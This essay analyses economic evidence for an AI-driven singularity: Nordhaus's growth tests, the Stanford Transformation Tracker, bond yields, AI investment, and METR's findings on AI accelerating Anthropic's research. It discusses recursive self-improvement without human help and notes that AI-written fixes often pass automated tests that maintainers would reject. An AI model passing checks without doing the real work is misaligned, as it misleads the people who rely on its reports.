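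These two shares should soon help to distinguish the scenarios. If the paper's curves are extended by one year from mid-2026, AI would do 1.9% of all work by mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 2.8% in the substantial one and 4.5% in the extreme one. By Hulten's formula, this would add about 0.1, 0.3 and 1.1 percentage points to that year's growth in total factor productivity. US labour productivity growth changed by almost a full point between 2024 and 2025, so a gain of 0.1 or 0.3 points would be too small to distinguish from normal variation, but an extra point would be easy to detect if it lasted two or three years.

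Adoption gives an earlier signal. Over the same year, the share of suitable work done with AI would grow by about 23% in the modest scenario, 56% in the substantial one and 89% in the extreme one. The share of US firms using AI has recently grown at an annual rate of about 49%, which is closest to the substantial scenario. But either share could grow quickly while the other changes little.

The elasticity of substitution is the hardest parameter to measure. At today's level of use and a gain of 42%, AI would have raised total factor productivity by about 0.25% if tasks could not replace each other (an elasticity of 0), and by about 0.29% if the elasticity were 1. Nobody can measure national productivity accurately enough to detect a difference of 0.04%. Even with the use and gains that the substantial scenario assumes for 2030, the difference would be only about 0.6%. But the elasticity determines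 whether automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by 10 or by 100.

Studies of earlier technologies do not settle the matter either. Korinek and colleagues took their elasticity of one half from earlier work on automation, which traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and a value for broad occupations may not hold for the small tasks within a job. Spending would be a better guide to the elasticity than growth. If AI makes a kind of work much cheaper and customers spend a smaller share of their money on it, as happened with computers, the elasticity is probably below 1. Researchers could check this first in translation or customer support, where AI already does much of the work, without waiting for a change in national output.

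## Economic tests for an approaching singularity

The elasticity of substitution is hard to measure directly, but a high value should affect ordinary economic statistics in predictable ways. In 2015 Nordhaus worked out what those effects would be and looked for them in US data. Economists have since revised his tests and added others that use interest rates and investment, which respond to expectations as well as past events.

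### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus's main model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers and software. Information capital improves quickly while labour hardly grows. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on information capital as it gets cheaper. In simplified form, output grows at

g = κ·(h + k) + (1 − κ)·n

where κ is capital's share of income, h is the rate at which capital improves, k is the growth in its quantity and n is the growth of labour. As κ approaches 1, output comes almost entirely from something that output can buy, so faster growth pays for more capital, which makes growth faster still. If the elasticity is below 1, κ falls towards zero and even miraculous computers eventually stop mattering.

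In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth takes off only after about 70 years. It takes this long because the ratio of capital's income to labour's is proportional to effective capital per worker raised to the power of only 0.2. For capital's share of income to go from 40% to 80%, that ratio must rise sixfold, so effective capital per worker must rise about 7,800-fold (6⁵). If it grows by 15% a year, that takes 64 years.

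Nordhaus put the singularity at the point where growth passes 20% a year, which in his simulation happens when capital's share passes 80%. He also considered how consumers could speed up growth by spending a rising share of their money on the goods that improve fastest.

| Series | What it should do before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers' spending on goods with fast-falling prices | Take a rising share | Slightly falling share, which lowers growth by 0.1 points a year or less | Negative |
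| Productivity growth | Speed up | Average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, declining slightly | Negative |
| Capital share | Rise towards 100% | Up by nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive, 80% in about 2100 |
| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Fall ever faster | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital relative to output, adjusted for quality | Rise very fast | Fell 0.2% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
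| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Software rose from 0.7% to 1.6% between 1990 and 2012 | Positive, more than 100 years away |
| Wage growth | Speed up | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

Five of the seven results were negative, and the two positive trends were slow enough to need about a century to reach the critical level. In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson added that the best estimates of the elasticity between labour and capital were below 1, which rules out a singularity in this model. But he noted that other economic models of a singularity are possible.

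Bad statistics are unlikely to have hidden a boom. The tests of the capital share and of information capital's share use money values, so they don't depend on how well statisticians measure quality. For productivity, Nordhaus calculated that missing 10 percentage points of growth a year in the information products consumers buy, which are about 2.5% of output, would understate national growth by 0.025 points. His inputs give 0.25 points, and a similar error makes his estimate for free internet services about a third of what his assumptions imply. The two corrected estimates add up to roughly a third of a point a year, which is large enough to matter in a debate about slow growth but tiny compared with 20% annual growth.

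The more serious weakness is the projection. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, objected that Nordhaus relied on a fairly small amount of short-term data and an opinionated model of technological change. The model holds the elasticity constant, but if AI learns to do work that computers could not do before, labour becomes easier to replace, and a trend from 2000 to 2013 is weak evidence about the following decades.

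### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's twelve-series Transformation Tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and information capital's share. The Lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unsure which way the ratio should move. Nordhaus expected quality-adjusted capital to grow faster than output, whereas the Lab expects each unit of capital eventually to produce ever more. The Lab also left out direct estimates of the elasticity, which decides the outcome in Nordhaus's model, because they are hard to keep current and interpret.

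The Lab's additions include the network-adjusted capital share, which measures how much of a purchase goes to capital once suppliers are included. Suppose a customer pays £100 for a device, and the manufacturer pays £40 to owners of capital, £20 to workers and £40 to a supplier. If the supplier divides its £40 equally between capital and labour, capital receives £60 in total, or 60%. If the share reached 100%, machines would be making more machines with no paid human work anywhere in the chain.

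The Lab grades each series in five steps:

1. It transforms the series so that a rise points towards transformation. For a share p, it uses ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to the data from the start of the sample, usually 1997, to 2019. The model allows a good or bad year to carry over into the next.
3. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and refits the trend to each one, to allow for uncertainty about the trend itself.
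4. From each refitted model, it simulates values after 2019. It centres them on the trend's 2010 level, as if the trend had gone flat in that year.
5. It compares a one-year average of the real data with the simulated values. At or below the 20th percentile, the evidence is contradictory. From there to the 80th it is neutral, from the 80th to the 95th it is mild, and from the 95th upwards it is strong.

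The grades for 1 July 2026 were as follows.

| Grade | Series | The Lab's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share | Long upward trend continues |
| Strong | Software and research as a share of business's fixed assets | Long upward trend continues |
| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate | High, but not decisively outside its past range |
| Mild | Computing and communications equipment as a share of equipment | Back to the level of the early 2000s |
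| Mild | Software as a share of software and research | Rising since the pandemic |
| Mild | Growth in electricity generation | Slightly above average |
| Neutral | Output growth | Near its historical average |
| Neutral | Total factor productivity growth | No break from recent levels |
| Neutral | Labour productivity growth | No break from recent levels |
| Neutral | Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | Flat or slightly falling |
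| Neutral | Highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector | Flat, below its earlier peak |
| Neutral | Growth in energy consumption | Near its historical average |

No series was graded contradictory. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) graded two series strong, three mild and seven neutral for May, so one series had moved up from neutral to mild. The Lab aims to update the tracker every month, but in late August it still showed the July grades.

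The series that have moved mostly measure what firms buy, such as software, computers and electricity. The growth series have not moved. Nordhaus found much the same pattern in 2015, when capital's share and information capital's share were rising but productivity growth was not. Productivity growth has risen since then, but too little for the tracker to distinguish the rise from the fluctuations since 1997.

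### How many grades chance would produce

If nothing unusual were happening, chance alone would put about 2.4 of the twelve series above the 80th percentile (12 × 0.20), including 0.6 above the 95th (12 × 0.05). It would also produce about 2.4 contradictory grades. The tracker has six series above the 80th percentile, including two above the 95th, and no contradictory grades.

If the series were independent, six or more would pass the 80th percentile only about 2% of the time, and two or more would pass the 95th about 12% of the time. But they are not independent, because software enters two of them, electricity is part of energy use, and labour productivity growth depends on output growth. If the twelve series were six pairs that moved together, three or more pairs would pass the 80th percentile about 10% of the time, so six series passing it would be weak evidence against chance.

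The 2010 baseline matters more than the correlation. The chance figures assume that each trend went flat in 2010. But if a series has been rising by 0.3 points a year since the 1990s, and its normal fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 points, then by 2026 it would be 4.8 points, or 2.4 standard deviations, above its 2010 level. It would get a strong grade even though its trend had not changed. This applies to both series with strong grades, since the Lab's stated reason in each case is that an old trend has continued. A steady upward drift also makes a contradictory grade unlikely, which helps to explain why there are none.

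The Lab chose this baseline so that a falling series would have to recover its lost ground before it counted as evidence, and because it regards the persistence of a trend as evidence in itself. This is reasonable if the question is whether the economy is moving towards the state that the theory describes. It doesn't help show whether AI has changed the economy's direction, because the capital share was already rising long before ChatGPT. To answer that, the Lab would have to compare each series with its old trend extended to 2026 and treat a series that merely continued its trend as neutral.

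### Interest rates

Interest rates could in principle rise years before growth does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the standard theory of saving. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. In both cases, lenders would demand higher real (inflation-adjusted) rates. In an earlier online post, they noted that real rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low. They argued that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly wrong.

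A simple version of the theory shows how strong the signal should be. If people value each extra dollar in inverse proportion to how much they already spend, the yearly real rate is roughly their impatience plus the growth rate they expect. Take a 30-year bond, and let q be the probability that, by the time it pays out, AI has either killed everyone or made them so rich that an extra dollar is almost worthless. The bond is then worth only 1 − q times as much as before, and its annual yield rises by about

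−ln(1 − q) ÷ 30

This is 0.35 percentage points if q is 10%, 0.7 points if q is 20% and 2.3 points if q is 50%. Investors could therefore take transformative AI quite seriously without moving yields much. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the 30-year real yield on US government bonds at 2.7%. With impatience of 1% a year and ordinary growth of 2%, the theory predicts a yield of 3% without AI, which leaves no room for a positive q. With no impatience it predicts 2%, and a q of about 19% would account for the remaining 0.7 points. Nobody knows people's impatience to within a percentage point, so the yield can't show which reading is right. It is, however, evidence against a market consensus that explosive growth is near.

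A second approach examines how yields move when a company releases a major AI model, which avoids the problem of interpreting yield levels. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reports that long-term yields typically fell after releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, that means investors became less optimistic about growth, less afraid of extinction, or both. But a release moves prices only to the extent that it surprises investors. An impressive model that was slightly worse than they expected would lower yields even if they thought transformative AI was likely.

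Economists also disagree about which way interest rates should move. Maresca (2025) found that expectations of transformative AI could push rates up well before any breakthrough. His later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), models growth rising from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe bonds falls to nearly zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe rate rises by only half a percentage point. The tracker counts a rise in the ten-year rate as evidence of transformation, which fits Chow and colleagues' theory but not Maresca's later one.

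### What AI investment implies

Companies also reveal their expectations through what they build. Wachter and Wachter found that total capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Wachter and Wachter expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. They then asked how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to break even.

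In their model, the amount of capital a firm wants is proportional to productivity. If productivity in the AI sector jumps by a factor m, firms want m times as much capital, and they must keep replacing a quarter of it every year as it wears out. Total spending over the four years from 2024 to 2027 is then

I = K₀·(0.25 + m − 1 + 3 × 0.25·m)

K₀ is the firms' capital before the boom, which Wachter and Wachter estimate at $620 billion (155 ÷ 0.25). Spending over the four years totals $2,452 billion, which gives m ≈ 2.7. Three quarters of that total was still a forecast when they published in June 2026, but m is not very sensitive to the forecast. If spending in 2027 only equalled that of 2026, m would be about 2.4. It is more sensitive to the starting point. Spending in 2022 included things like Amazon's warehouses, and if only half of it was for AI and the other half has stayed constant since,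 m rises to about 4.4.

In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, a sector that produced about 3% of output jumps 2.7-fold, adding about 5% to the economy by 2030. They then allow for two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% |
| Transformative | One | 50% |
| "Singularity" | Two | 25% |

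In the last scenario, output is 58% higher by 2030 according to the abstract, but about 40% higher according to the introduction. Wachter and Wachter assumed these probabilities rather than estimating them from the investment data, and chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Their "singularity" is milder than Nordhaus's because it consists of two large jumps rather than growth that keeps accelerating.

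They estimate a longer-run probability from share prices. US companies pay out about 1% of their market value in dividends, which at normal required returns implies that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of a jump of this size would produce that growth. The 4% figure is probably too high because it attributes all the growth to AI, including the 2% or so that investors would expect anyway. Removing that 2% alone lowers the estimate to about 3%. The estimate also leaves out the large amount of cash that companies return by buying back their own shares.

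The estimate of 2.7 depends on the executives being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that their method identifies the boom that managers believe has happened. Telecommunications firms spent up to about 1.5% of US output a year in the late 1990s, partly on fibre-optic cable that later demand did not justify, and applying the same method to that spending would have implied a productivity boom. AI firms may also overinvest because each hopes to win most of the market. When Wachter and Wachter treated each firm as if it expected to be the sole survivor, the implied jump still ranged from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. This addresses the worry about competition for market share, but not the one about a bubble. Investment data are therefore good evidence that well-informed firms expect large gains, but much weaker evidence that the gains will come.

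### Whether the tests would warn in time

Nordhaus wrote in 2015 that the displacement of labour "will flash sufficient warning signals", and in the 2021 version, whose opening appears in Climateer Investing's *Professor Nordhaus* (2024), that the tests "can give early warning signs". Whether the tests can give warning in time depends on how fast growth accelerates.

On Shenk's illustrative path, growth climbs from 2% to 25% in nine years. If ordinary fluctuations have a standard deviation of 2 points, the 80th percentile of output growth is 3.7% and the 95th is 5.3%. Growth that rises smoothly along this path passes the first threshold in the third year and the second in the fourth, about six years before it reaches 25%. That would be useful warning, even if statisticians took a year to publish and revise the figures. If growth went from 2% to 25% in two years, the same test would detect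 the change only when it was nearly over. The Lab chose direct measures of economic impact over "more leading, speculative indicators", so the growth series in its tracker can only confirm a change that has begun.

In Nordhaus's model, the capital share starts rising long before growth takes off. With an elasticity of 1.25 and effective capital growing by 15% a year, it rises by about two thirds of a percentage point a year from the start. The actual share has been rising by nearly half a point a year since 2000, for reasons that Nordhaus said economists did not understand well. Some of that rise may come from housing or measurement errors. A slow rise therefore does little to show whether a singularity is coming.

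In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, capital's share rises between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 by about 0.2 points a year in the modest case, 1.1 in the substantial case and 4.2 in the extreme case. Nothing in the record since 2000 resembles the extreme case, and two years of data should be enough to recognise it. The tracker would not show it, however, because the capital share already has the highest grade. The Lab could fix this by also grading how fast the share is changing.

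The tests can also give false alarms. With twelve independent series, chance alone would give at least one a strong grade in 46% of readings, so a single strong grade means little. The network-adjusted capital share for electronics may be the best of the twelve to watch. A general rise in the capital share can come from rents or market power. But growth without a labour constraint requires machines that make more machines with little human help, and the electronics industry makes the chips. If that process has started, capital's share in electronics should rise early, but in July 2026 it was flat or falling slightly.

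## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies now use AI to build better AI, and the newest evidence suggests this is speeding up their work. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mainly because its researchers use AI. The estimate is uncertain, and a doubling at one company does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Forecasts of a singularity depend more on whether AI is speeding up AI research than on any effect AI has had on jobs or output so far.

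### Why the effect could stay hidden

Unlike better accounting software, which only makes accounting cheaper, better AI for research helps an AI company build its next model, which helps build the one after that. The end point of this loop is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help. The Anthropic Institute's scenarios include only a weak version of the loop, so their growth figures could be far too low if the loop is strong.

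The loop could run for some time before jobs or output changed noticeably, because few people work on advanced AI. Suppose the leading companies employ 20,000 researchers and AI doubles what each one achieves. The companies gain the equivalent of 20,000 extra researchers, or about 0.01% of US employment. Output elsewhere changes little until the companies release better models and customers reorganise their work around them. Release also takes time. The models behind the acceleration at Anthropic date from the previous six months, and the company had not released them when METR reported, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

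### When progress accelerates

A common way to describe the loop is the equation

dA/dt = R^λ·A^φ

A is the ability of AI systems, dA/dt is how much A rises in a year, and R is research effort. λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort gives only twice the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. φ measures how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make new ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy ones.

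While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI does the research, R grows in step with A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = A^(λ + φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, A^(λ + φ − 1), which rises with A only if λ + φ is more than 1. The table shows how long each doubling of AI ability takes if the first takes 12 months.

| Doubling | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.2 (sum 0.8) | λ = 0.7, φ = 0.3 (sum 1) | λ = 0.8, φ = 0.4 (sum 1.2) |
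|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 13.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Fifth | 20.9 months | 12 months | 6.9 months |
| Tenth | 41.8 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |

With a sum of 1.2, ability would become infinite in less than eight years, so some limit outside the equation would have to stop it. Early on, the paths are hard to tell apart. The third doubling ends after about 42 months with a sum of 0.8 and after about 32 months with a sum of 1.2, and noise in test scores could easily hide most of that difference.

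AI can speed up progress a great deal even when λ + φ is below 1, because companies keep adding people, money and chips. The total stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If these other inputs grow at a steady rate x and multiply what AI contributes to research, then in the long run A grows at λx ÷ (1 − λ − φ), compared with λx ÷ (1 − φ) without AI's help. With λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.2, AI's help makes progress four times as fast, but progress would still slow down if the other inputs stopped growing. A company could therefore double its pace without being close to a self-sustaining loop.

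### Chips and experiments

The main objection to the simple equation is that research needs experiments as well as ideas. An AI system may propose a thousand changes to a training method, but the company needs chips to test them. Suppose ideas and computing power matter equally, so that R is the square root of their product, and only ideas grow with A. This halves the loop's λ. In the case with λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.4, their sum falls from 1.2 to 0.8, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If ideas could not replace experiments at all, extra ideas would be useless once every chip was busy.

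Better AI could loosen this limit by choosing more informative experiments or writing programs that need fewer chips. METR examined algorithms, training data and the computing power for training and experiments at Anthropic, and found no evidence of a limit that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR changed its view several times during the investigation and is not confident in the conclusion. The public cannot check the analysis because Anthropic removed it from the published version.

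People can be a bottleneck too. Anthropic found that human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Programmers in ordinary firms have found much the same.

### What the companies report

Anthropic rates AI's part in its research on a six-step scale, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working fully on its own). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. In more than 90% of the work, AI was at least a collaborator, doing "large chunks of work under close human direction". AI had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

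Anthropic produced these figures and used its own models to make the ratings. The figures measure who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A doubling of research speed would have to come mostly from AI's help with work that people still lead.

OpenAI also judges its own progress, and in September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart of OpenAI's own data, which shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and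 roughly $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart is good evidence that researchers use AI much more, but spending also rises when a model costs more to run, and the chart does not measure what the researchers achieved.

Anthropic says its contributors now merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note from METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to convert this into research speed, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and their other work is 1, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate depends surprisingly little on the elasticity. It is about 2.7 at an elasticity of one half and 4 if either kind of work can fully replace the other, and it never falls below 2.

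The weak point is the assumption that the new code is as valuable as the old. A reader of the note pointed out that if researchers could not replace other work with code at all, the amount of useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore means that either code replaces other work fairly well or much of the new code is worth little. The second explanation is plausible because programmers elsewhere have produced far more code but only somewhat more software. Kwa adds that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

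### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It had scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with staff. METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its 5 November report is the best independent evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

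The main public evidence is a trend in benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Drawing also on nonpublic evidence, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

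Anthropic had given lower estimates. In its August risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models. METR also read a private version of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

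These figures may differ partly because they count different things. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace of research has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would then be 1.2, so AI would make research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), which is less than a doubling. However, 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one. That statement rests partly on what Anthropic expects from its next models.

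METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, since compute was growing no faster than before. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours argues that such causes cannot explain why the acceleration has lasted. The timing also fits AI as a cause, since the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Still, a new method can speed up progress even if AI is not speeding up the research. For example, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and credited reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

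Critics have found several weaknesses in the trend:

- **A single large model.** The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for the jump lowers the acceleration from about 2 to 1.4. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it would make research only about 1.3 times as fast.
- **A slow starting period.** Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress since then look fast.
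- **Catching up.** Anthropic's acceleration is smaller when compared with rival companies' models than with its own past, so it may partly have been closing a gap.
- **Easy marking.** The tests have clear right answers. In METR's *Notes*, a study from March found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written software fixes that pass a standard automated test.

Ord's objection is strong against the public evidence because the choice of models changes the slope so much. It matters less if Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, is right that the scores were not METR's main reason. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this criticism. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he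 defended the cuts as commercially necessary and said the details might help other companies go faster. He also said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures in informal polls in October. Users of the most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual gains do not add up to a faster company. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small staff survey. Respondents to METR's survey of technical workers also reported a larger gain in speed (a median of three times) than in the value of their work.

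### What AI agents can do alone

METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do the research themselves. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The agents worked on each question for six days with thousands of dollars of computing power, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

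Unpublished papers are a good choice because the agents cannot have seen the answers in training. But there were only two papers, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. The result fits METR's findings, since a tool that does all the engineering can speed up a researcher who supplies the questions and judges the answers.

In a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as fast as possible, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, as The Decoder reports. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. By its estimate, people would achieve about a 4% improvement for $10,000. The models made only small contributions.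 The test predates the newest models, and METR calls its estimate of human cost very uncertain.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples in an orchard. Suppose the orchard has 100 apples and the robot can reach 30. It picks them in a day, and the harvest jumps, but then it has nothing to do until someone builds a taller robot. A burst of AI improvements may likewise come from a stock of easy ideas that nobody had time to try, and it could end when they run out. But each better model can make use of harder ideas, so continued progress would depend on whether new models arrive before the ideas within reach run out.

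### Whether the loop can sustain itself

The writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks the feedback loop in which improvements in AI lead to further improvements is far from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. In a simple version of the loop, each improvement brings a further improvement r times as large, and the loop sustains itself when r reaches 1. Naam's estimate would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the whole chain of further improvements would add only 11% to 25% to the original one.

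Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Returns diminish, so each gain in ability adds less speed than the one before, and further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report has weakened that last argument but not the others, since a company can speed up while its returns diminish. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam that returns are diminishing. They found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, and their model suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find, which means a low φ.

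In July, METR (2026) published a note by two of its researchers, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, on a paper they wrote with seven other economists. The paper uses simple models of how AI may accelerate AI research to study whether to expect faster growth in AI capabilities. Trends in past scores cannot show this by themselves.

Dwarkesh Patel, who thought in 2025 that AI could not learn on the job, is more optimistic about AI research. He compares it to mathematics, where models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He argues that in both fields AI can try a huge number of approaches without tiring. But AI researchers often have to run an expensive experiment to learn whether an idea works, while mathematicians can check a proof without chips. The comparison is therefore strongest for improvements that small, quick tests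 can confirm.

Naam's later article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI and Google data on how their staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than well-known forecasts had implied. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has not released equally detailed figures. He and METR may both be right, since METR measured tasks with clear answers at one company and Naam looked at messier work at two others. If messy work is what limits research, rising scores will overstate how much faster the next model arrives.

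The most informative test would be a period in which a company added chips more slowly. Progress would keep accelerating if λ + φ is above 1, although perhaps from a lower level, and would slow if it is below 1. No company has published data from such a period. Until one does, a doubled pace is strong evidence that AI helps with research but weak evidence about whether λ + φ is above 1.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not make AI better at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common assumption that AI will surpass people in every field soon after it automates AI research. Coding and AI research give quick feedback that many other kinds of work lack, so skill in them may carry over slowly to medicine or management. Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread like earlier technologies, takes recursive self-improvement seriously as a possible break with the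 past in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), but argues that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

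## Comparing AI with past technologies

Nobody has data on an economy in which AI does most of the work, so forecasters compare AI with earlier changes. Their forecasts depend largely on which comparison they choose. Steam and electricity suggest decades of gradual gains, while the shift to farming suggests an enormous jump in growth. Engines made horses almost useless to farmers, and AI might likewise make human labor almost useless.

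### How a reference-class forecast works

After choosing a reference class, the forecaster works out how often each outcome occurred in it (the base rate) and adjusts for what is special about the new case. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The team expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman asked one member, a curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team finished after eight years.

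That forecast worked because there were many similar teams, anybody could recognise one, and the expert remembered the failures as well as the successes. Forecasters of AI lack these advantages.

The base rate for AI bringing explosive growth depends on which past changes it is compared with. Steam, electricity and computing did not bring explosive growth, so the base rate among those technologies is zero out of three. The shifts to farming and to industry each raised the growth rate many times over, so the base rate among great economic transitions is two out of two. Steam power belongs to both classes, as a single technology and as part of the Industrial Revolution.

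### Comparisons that suggest gradual change

AI is usually classed as a general-purpose technology, like steam and electricity. Such technologies eventually had large effects but added little to growth in any one year. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam added at most about 0.4 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, and that this peak came nearly a century after James Watt's 1769 patent. Electrifying factories also took decades to raise productivity.

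Economists label a technology "general-purpose" after it has spread, so the class omits inventions that looked just as promising and then stalled. In the 1950s, many people would have included nuclear power. Forecasts based on this class therefore overstate the chance that a promising technology will matter. The class is also weak evidence about the largest effect a technology could have, because every technology in it left plenty of work that only people could do.

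Past fears of mass unemployment support the same conclusion. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and in 1964 worries about automation led the US government to set up a national commission. Permanent joblessness did not follow in either case, and five years after the commission was set up, US unemployment was 3.5%. But many British workers waited most of their lives for the gains from industrialization. The economic historian Robert Allen found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%.

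Earlier AI booms also disappointed. According to the essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. Britain cut AI research funding after a critical report in 1973, and in the late 1980s companies lost interest in "expert systems", programs that followed rules written by specialists. Two busts are a small sample, and today's AI companies have far more paying customers than those of the 1980s. These booms are also a better guide to the next few years than to the next fifty, because a technology can disappoint investors twice and still succeed later.

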